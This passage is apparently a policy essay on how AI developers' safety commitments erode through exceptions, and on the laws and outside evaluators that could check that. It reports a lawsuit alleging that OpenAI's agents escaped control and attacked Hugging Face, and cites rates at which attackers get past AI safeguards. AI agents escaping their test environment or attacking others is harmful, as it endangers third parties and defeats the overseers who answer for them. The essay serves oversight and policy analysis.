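"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses exist, its best choice is to protect them with dams. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the dams. If it could rule out the dams in advance, nobody would want to live there. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

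Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a product, the public would gain if everyone could make it, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less. Governments therefore fix the length of a patent in advance.

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment follows the equation u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u* is its natural rate, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, x is actual inflation and λ is a positive constant. The government can push unemployment below u* only by producing more inflation than people expect. But people learn to expect the extra inflation, so xᵉ rises to match x, and the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment.

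An AI developer could face a similar problem with a large contract. Suppose it has promised never to supply a model without the exploit classifier, and an agency offers it $100 million for the model with the classifier off. The model is worth $130 million to the agency, which could instead spend $10 million reorganising so that it could work with the classifier on. The developer expects that turning the classifier off would do $40 million of harm to other people, and it cares about that harm as much as about its own money.

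| Outcome | Value to the developer | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier off | $60 million (100 − 40) | $30 million (130 − 100) |
| Classifier on, and the agency adapts | $100 million | $20 million (130 − 100 − 10) |
| No contract | 0 | 0 |

If the agency refuses to adapt, the developer must choose between $60 million and nothing, so it breaks its promise. The agency can predict this, so it refuses. But if the developer couldn't break the promise, the agency would have to choose between $20 million and nothing, and it would adapt, leaving the developer $40 million better off.

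This developer has a problem because the agency doesn't believe it, not because it is greedy. It counts every dollar of harm to strangers. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* makes the same point about governments that say they will stop compensating flood victims. People who remember earlier bailouts may treat the announcement as "cheap talk".

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and they wanted changing those rules to be slow and difficult except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could legislate rules for fiscal and monetary policy that took effect only after two years. They were writing about governments, so applying their argument to AI companies is an extrapolation. The example also assumes that the agency can't buy a similar model from anyone else.

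### Exceptions without drift

A binding standard still needs exceptions, because the bank's security team has a good reason to want exploits. Several designs could allow exceptions without letting them accumulate unnoticed. Kydland and Prescott's proposals support two of these designs, emergency exceptions and delays. The case for two others, expiry dates and a cumulative ceiling, is an inference from how exceptions add up.

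The developer can write an exception before anyone asks for it. Its standard might let any customer have the classifier turned off while testing the customer's own systems, with full logs. Staff would then decide only whether the bank meets those conditions. Anthropic did something similar in October 2024, when it put the conditions for exempting trusted users into its framework. Because of time inconsistency, it helps that the developer chooses the conditions before it knows who will apply or how much they will pay. This benefit disappears if the conditions use words like "trusted" or "emergency" without defining them, because somebody then has to interpret those words while the contract is being negotiated.

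An expiry date makes the developer decide again whether to allow an exemption, but it does little if renewal is a formality. A developer that grants ten new exemptions every quarter will have 120 in force after three years if none expires. If each lasts 90 days and the developer renews half of those that expire, the number will never rise above 20. If it renews 95% of them, it will have about 92 after three years.

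Expiry dates should be set on exceptions rather than on commitments, so that a failure to renew restores a safeguard instead of removing it. In 2024 leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge to reduce the risks of AI to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and the conference where they had signed it made no effort to replace it in 2025, according to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

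A cumulative ceiling limits the total risk from all exceptions, and would have stopped the reviewer in the earlier example after seven. Since nobody can measure risk precisely, in practice the ceiling would probably have to limit something countable, such as the number of people who can use the model without the classifier. With a ceiling of 2,000 users, a developer could admit 26 organisations with 75 users each. The next organisation would have to accept fewer seats or wait for another's exemption to lapse.

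A ceiling on the number of approved users would give staff a reason to turn down weak applications, because each approval would take a place that a better applicant might need. The developer might still give the places to whoever paid most. The ceiling would also count careful and careless firms equally, so it would work best alongside vetting. The developer would have to keep measuring from the original baseline, since a ceiling of "10% more users than last year" would rise every year.

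The idea that a developer should give notice before changing its release standards follows from Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay on new policy rules. Two years would probably be too long for AI, because a developer may release several generations of models in that time, but 90 days could be enough for customers, employees and legislators to object. The delay should apply only to loosening a standard, so that a developer that discovers a danger can tighten its safeguards the same day.

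Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. A developer that had bound itself to give 90 days' notice before relaxing a safeguard couldn't have agreed in time, and the Pentagon would have known this before it set the deadline. The Pentagon might then have negotiated for longer, or gone to another supplier sooner. Giving notice is also harder when the work is classified, though a developer could announce, without describing any operation, that it planned to relax a class of safeguard for government customers.

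### National security and the nuclear comparison

A rule that is hard to change can still set the wrong threshold. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an April 2025 paper by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, argued that talk of an AI arms race with China had weakened the thresholds for acceptable risk. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and Khlaaf had criticised OpenAI's deletion of its military ban in 2024.

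Proponents of fixed release standards compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union, but he did not conclude that the race justified accepting more danger. He recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life, and setting a design target at least a thousand times lower.

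Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society's representatives should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies now do both. They also accuse the companies of borrowing safety engineering terms while changing their meaning. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally a structured argument that a system meets a limit already set for a specific use. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind instead described using a safety case to set the limit.

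Khlaaf and West's account of the arms-race argument has some support. When Google removed its pledge on weapons, two of its executives said that democracies should lead in AI. But Khlaaf and West don't compare AI thresholds from before and after such arguments became common. AI never had an agreed threshold, so their evidence mainly shows that AI developers use looser standards than nuclear engineers, not that national security caused the difference. They also treated claims about models acting on their own as speculative, which looks less convincing since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

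Safety engineers grade a protective system by how often it fails when needed, and their standards are very demanding. The lowest of four grades allows a failure rate between 1% and 10%, and the highest allows between 0.001% and 0.01%. A classifier that missed 5% of exploit requests would reach only the lowest grade. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten tries, using results for models released up to July 2025. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 7% per try (1 − 0.5^(1/10)), also in the lowest grade.

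The comparison with a reactor valve is inexact because attackers look for new ways to make a safeguard fail. A failure rate measured last month may be a poor guide to how the safeguard will handle an attack invented this week. Still, the grades show how specific a release standard could be. A developer could at least publish the failure rate it accepts so that others can dispute it.

Khlaaf and West would probably not be satisfied with a fixed standard that a developer wrote for itself, since they want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the limits. They also argue that engineers can judge safety only for a particular use, and point out that aviation authorities certify specific designs rather than vehicles in general. A developer could still apply one standard to public, enterprise and government versions if every version had to meet the same limit on severe harm and the tests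 depended on the use. A model that helps choose military targets would need tests that a bank's model doesn't, but the developer couldn't exempt it from the limit just because the customer was an army.

### What the law now fixes

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

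The law requires developers to explain their approach to safety, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them to meet. A developer could comply by loosening its framework, publishing the new version and giving a reason. The deadline also lets it publish that explanation after making the change, without notifying the public beforehand. The maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, or half of one per cent of a $200 million contract, though a developer that broke its framework repeatedly could owe more, and might care more about the publicity than the fine.

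California's SB 53 has large gaps for government customers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", according to the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a contract that required secrecy about a model's safeguards could arguably override the duty to publish them.

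Developers can redact their documents to protect national security, but they must describe the redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. When they release a model, they must also report its "generally applicable" restrictions on use. That wording seems not to cover exceptions written for a single customer.

New York's RAISE Act, enforceable from January 2027, has the same 30-day rule for material changes. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and creates an office that can add publication requirements, so New York could later demand more detail about revisions without passing another law.

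In the European Union, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must review their frameworks at least once a year. Zhu reports that they must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework has changed. This gives the AI Office the material it needs to check whether a developer has described its changes fully.

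The EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because EU member states keep responsibility for their own national security. A system that a developer also sells to businesses should remain under the Act, but one built only for an army or an intelligence agency may not. A developer that makes a separate model for a government may therefore face fewer EU rules than one that sells the government its ordinary model.

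### Listing every change

Zhu argues that California and the EU ask developers for the wrong document. California requires a justification, which explains why a framework changed, while the EU requires a changelog, which can be as general as "we clarified our thresholds". Neither has to identify each promise that changed. Zhu also found no sign so far that California's requirement has made developers' accounts more complete, but had only eight revisions to compare.

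Under Zhu's proposed enumeration duty, a developer would list every material change to a commitment, state whether each change strengthened or weakened it, and let readers check the list against the text. DeepMind's entry for September 2025 might have read: "AI research threshold: removed the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress; weaker." Readers would have learned much more from that one line than from DeepMind's announcement that it had sharpened its definitions.

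A redline, which marks every difference between two versions, would meet the duty automatically. Zhu checked a redline of Anthropic's framework from version 3.0 to version 3.1. It showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of them. But a redline doesn't show which changes are important, and for two of the five it didn't make clear whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu warns that a developer could follow the rule in form only, by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the few that matter.

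Readers also need the earlier versions of a standard to verify what changed. Anthropic publishes an itemised changelog for its separate compliance framework, covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But it withdrew the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't check the changelog against the original text.

The proposal would help most with identifying the original baseline. Someone who checks a developer against its current framework will unknowingly accept every earlier weakening, whereas a complete set of lists would let them trace a promise back to 2023. The lists would not cover the bank's exemption or an army's contract, because neither changes the framework. A developer could also list its exceptions without naming customers, giving the type of customer, the safeguard reduced and the expiry date, though this extension is an inference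 from Zhu's argument.

### When a fixed standard fails

A threshold set early may be wrong. Few people would want to make xAI's lax limit on dishonesty permanent, for example. The hypothetical test with 50 networks could also become useless if developers trained their models on similar networks. AI developers have only a few years of records to work from, whereas economists had decades of them when Kydland and Prescott thought steady rules were safer, even though the business cycle was poorly understood.

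The amendment procedure can partly solve this problem by making a standard easy to tighten and hard to loosen. A developer that knows it can't easily take back a promise will probably promise less, but a modest standard that holds may still be better than an ambitious one that the developer later withdraws.

Someone other than the developer could also review numerical thresholds on a schedule. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that may become outdated. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that depend on it. This gives the legislature a regular chance to correct the threshold without waiting for a company to object to it.

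A rigid rule can also fail all at once, as Anthropic's pause pledge did. In a hypothetical example, a strict rule prevents 100 units of harm a year while it lasts, but each year there is a 30% chance that the developer abandons it for good. A rule with some exceptions prevents only 80 units a year, but has a 5% chance of being abandoned. If both rules are in force in the first year, the strict rule will prevent an average of about 277 units over five years and the flexible one about 362. If the strict rule's chance of being abandoned were only 10%, it would prevent about 410 units and be the better choice.

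The case for exceptions therefore depends on how likely a developer is to abandon a rule that allows no exceptions. Developers have an interest in exaggerating that likelihood, because a company can always say it will drop a rule unless it gets some flexibility. An emergency clause can help, but if the developer alone decides what counts as an emergency, it might invoke the clause every few months, whenever a rival releases a new model.

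The objection about rivals is harder to answer. In the example of the $100 million contract, the agency adapted because it had no other supplier. If a rival offered a similar model at the same price without a classifier, the developer that kept its promise would lose the contract, and the harm would happen anyway. Something similar happened when the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

But a developer can keep the promise despite some competition. Adapting would cost the agency $10 million, so it will still choose the careful developer if that developer's model is worth over $10 million more to it than the rival's. A company therefore needs a clear lead to hold to its standard, though a smaller lead is enough if it lowers the cost of adapting, for example by correcting the classifier's mistakes.

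Governments could remove the rival's advantage by applying the same standard to every developer, but they face competitive pressure too. Kraus writes that France proposed extending the EU AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then France had Mistral, a promising AI company whose co-founder, a former government minister, warned that high compliance costs could kill it. California and New York have so far avoided setting a common level of protection. Because California's law doesn't apply where it conflicts with a federal contract, a developer that refused a federal agency's terms could still lose the work to a rival that accepted them.

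## Independent review of exceptions and releases

A release standard is worth little if only the developer checks whether it has been met. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that a competent body can observe what an organisation does, make the organisation justify it, and impose consequences. Rost finds all three conditions in US regulation of AI medical devices, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can later withdraw permission.

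### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers who read only the public policy will miss most exceptions, which are in contracts or the settings of particular accounts. They need a register of every exemption, the contracts behind them, and a sample of what customers did with the model. They should also decide themselves what to examine. NASA's outside safety regulators relied on the engineers to decide what to examine, so they could hardly correct the engineers' judgment.

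Outside testers of AI models have had a similar problem. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and depend on things like whether the company's monitors cover every use.

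The reviewer must also know what the original commitments were. An auditor who checks only the current text accepts past erosion as the standard, and her favourable report may make that erosion harder to challenge.

How a reviewer is appointed and paid also matters, and some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a randomised experiment, published in 2013, in which some plants were assigned an auditor at random. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment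 changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pay. Repeating an emissions reading is also much easier than repeating a judgment about an AI exemption.

Even a well-informed, independent reviewer can't stop exceptions from gradually weakening safety commitments unless she can delay an exception or publish her objections. Publishing works only if someone who reads the objections can act on them. Delaying an exception works before it has caused any harm, but someone has to decide what happens if she misses her deadline. If the exception then takes effect automatically, the developer benefits when the reviewer is overworked, but if the request lapses, a slow reviewer can block a justified exception.

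### A defence request from application to renewal

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry's cyber unit asks a developer to turn off the exploit classifier for 300 staff, with no end date. The unit wants to test "authorised" networks and keep all its logs on a classified system. The developer's standard allows exemptions only for customers who test their own systems with full logs, and it caps the number of exempt users at 2,000. There are already 1,850, so adding 300 would exceed the cap.

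The developer sends the reviewer the draft contract, the register of exemptions and every earlier version of the standard. She sees at once that 300 more users would bring the total to 2,150, above the limit of 2,000, so the unit can have at most 150 more until other exemptions lapse.

The word "authorised" is a bigger problem because it could cover breaking into a foreign network if the minister has authorised it. It isn't the reviewer's role to decide whether the state should do that. But the developer wrote this exception for customers testing their own systems, and can't extend it to attacks on other people's. To allow those, it would have to amend the standard openly, with 90 days' notice. The unit agrees to limit the exemption to the ministry's own networks.

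The developer and the ministry also have to compromise on the logs. The developer can't read records on a classified system, so its own monitoring can't make up for the missing classifier. Both sides agree to let a second reviewer with a security clearance, employed by neither of them, read a random sample of sessions inside the ministry.

The reviewer has 30 days to decide. On day 12, the unit finds intruders in its own network. An emergency term lets the developer immediately give ten people access for 14 days, and the reviewer examines that decision afterwards.

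She then approves 150 users for a year and publishes an entry that doesn't identify the unit. In it, she discloses that a defence customer has the exploit classifier turned off for 150 users, only on its own networks. She also discloses that cleared sampling is a partial substitute and that protection is below the original baseline.

The cleared reviewer reads 200 of the unit's 12,000 sessions during the year. If staff went outside the agreed networks in 2% of sessions, the sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If they did so in only 12 sessions, the chance is about 18%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting frequent violations than rare ones.

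The unit then asks to renew the exemption for 200 users and to add a contractor. The reviewer compares this request with the original promise, because it would look like a modest extension next to the current exemption. The cleared reviewer found five sessions aimed at a supplier's network, which suggests about 300 over the year. Sixty of the 150 approved users never used the model, and the officer who made the case for the exemption has left.

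She supports renewal for 90 users, after the unit has blocked the supplier's network, and tells the contractor to apply separately.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". That role is broad enough to include reviewing customer exemptions.

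Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun to get this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

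METR can also tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

METR's two reports of 5 November show some of what deep access can achieve, although they came from an earlier project with weaker publication rights. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private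 figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

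METR compared Anthropic's conduct with a line that Anthropic had written down beforehand, which is the kind of check needed to detect drift. Outsiders with only the August document could not have made that comparison. But they still can't check METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms of that project let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR's first reports under the October terms should show whether the narrower limits on what Anthropic can redact make much difference.

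Anthropic's evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR relies on donations and takes no fee, though the companies it works with give it free use of their models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and conceded when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against such ties.

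### OpenAI's pilots

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses some of the terms. The work lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce accepts no payment for it. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

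Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes the same criticism in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It points out that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

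Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get Transluce's unredacted findings. The Foundation controls the company, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The two who don't are Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, and Zico Kolter, who became the committee's chair in 2024, so the committee may be more independent than the whole board.

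Formal access is also less useful to outside evaluators if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but colleagues who heard only about the dismissals might well become more cautious.

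The pilots' main limitation for reviewing exceptions is their scope. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so the assessors could finish their work without looking at any Daybreak Red customer or government contract.

### The accord, federal testing and state law

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they made a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to the CNBC report, the companies and the White House had yet to settle who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and to whom they would report. The accord may still have had some effect, because OpenAI described its pilots as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

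The federal government can also test models itself. Executive Order 14409, a 2 June order on AI and cybersecurity, set up voluntary testing by the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast. Such testing can show how dangerous a model is before release, but it provides little information about exceptions the developer grants later. The scheme reportedly exempts open models from US developers. This spares small developers a burden, but it seems odd from a safety point of view because a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge the federal effort as a whole. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new federal process for advanced AI remained confidential.

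State law could make review compulsory. Illinois plans annual audits from 2028, and OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported requiring them. Companies can ask embedded evaluators to leave, but they couldn't opt out of an audit required by law. Audits may still miss weakened commitments if they check each developer against its current framework. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause two years before the Illinois audits are due to start, so auditors using that standard would not treat the missing pledge as a failure.

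California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which can help keep out unqualified firms and reveal conflicts of interest. But a developer could still pick the most accommodating auditor on the list, whereas in Gujarat someone other than the audited company chose the auditor.

| Arrangement | Access to customer exceptions | Baseline | Pay and appointment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Within the scope of Amodei's pledge | METR has already tested Anthropic against a written threshold | Donations; Anthropic invited it | Can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions |
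| Accenture at Anthropic | Within the scope of the same pledge | Unsettled | Anthropic chooses and pays | Standards for reporting unsettled when announced |
| OpenAI's pilots | Outside the announced focus | Varies by assessment | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI approves its staff | Can publish, with redactions and limits on internal models |
| White House accord | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Voluntary |
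| Federal testing | Looks at models before release | Many details confidential | A government agency | Voluntary for developers |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also investigate a developer without being invited. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how it tests its models. His office alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The office says OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It also says the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times, though no court has tested any of these claims.

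The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman says the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

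The case concerns OpenAI's own tests, not exemptions for customers. But it could also matter for exemptions if the court accepts that a company can break the law by giving the public false assurances about its safeguards. A developer that advertised a classifier as covering every user while quietly exempting large customers might then be liable.

The suit also shows that compulsory powers can work slowly. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and according to the complaint, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, METR's six guests at Anthropic may have learned more in their first weeks than a state investigator did in two months.

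### Who can review classified use

An evaluator working inside a developer can see only what the developer can see. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, so METR couldn't have read them either, even with an employee's access. Reviewers without a security clearance may not be able to see the full contract.

The government's own position is awkward too. The National Security Agency runs the voluntary tests and belongs to the Pentagon, which buys the models. In June, the administration also decided which customers could have certain models. The agency is a sensible choice of tester because few organisations know as much about breaking into computers. But if an official finds that a model is very good at this, the skill that should concern a tester also makes the model more useful to the Pentagon.

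Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, already have clearances and access to records. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. His staff sampled 77 case files and found possible violations that the FBI hadn't identified in 17 of them. Their work was close to what the cleared reviewer did in the invented case, and the public could read a version of the results. But the letters dated from 2003 to 2005, and Congress had to order the review. A president can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

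Legislative committees can cut off money and change the law, but secrecy rules can stop their members from warning the public. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director replied, "No, sir." Wyden knew from classified briefings about the NSA's phone records programme, but he couldn't disclose it. The public learned of it three months later from a leak.

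The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency whose members hold security clearances, then examined the programme. In a public report in January 2014, it said it had found no threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board did good work, but only after a leak had exposed the programme. By early 2025, Trump had removed three of its members, leaving it without a quorum.

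A register could partly replace leaks as a way for overseers and the public to learn about exceptions. It would list each safeguard that the contract relaxes and the date the exception expires. The developer and the Pentagon would send it to the inspector general and the relevant committees. Cleared reviewers would check a sample of uses, and the public would get totals, without anyone having to reveal an operation.

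For classified work, officials who answer to Congress or the president should probably hold the power to delay. If an auditor chosen by a software company could delay a military operation, the Pentagon could object as Michael did to Anthropic's "approval role", and with better reason. An outside reviewer could still report to a committee that an exception had expanded beyond its original terms.

### Objections to outside review

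Critics doubt that the reviewers are independent. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small, has close social ties to the company's staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges some of these ties. Gyges adds that an accountant would normally have to step aside if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

METR's November reports are some evidence that reviewers have not been captured by the companies they review. METR contradicted Anthropic's public account shortly before the company was due to sell shares, when a friendly reviewer would have had strong reason to wait. But METR had already agreed that the risks were low, so this was not the hardest possible test of its independence. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a pooled fund would help, though there are so few qualified evaluators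 that METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold exceptions, because knowing that 60 banks have no exploit classifier doesn't help anyone build a better model.

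Review also takes time. If a developer gets 100 requests a quarter and each takes two days to examine, it needs more than three full-time reviewers, half the size of METR's team at Anthropic. With fewer, banks will have to wait for approval while attackers carry on. To reduce the load, the developer could let requests that plainly meet its written conditions go ahead and have reviewers check a random sample afterwards. Reviewers could then focus on requests that only arguably meet the conditions or that exceed the ceiling.

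False assurance is harder to guard against. After the Hugging Face attack, the three outside investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". But a customer or legislator who hears only that independent experts investigated may assume that they looked at everything.

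Apollo and Transluce have promised to report what they couldn't assess and how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. A developer could still answer a question about an army's exemption by quoting a favourable finding about training. Reviewers can make that harder by listing on the first page which exceptions they examined, which they didn't, and which version of the developer's safety commitment they used as their standard.
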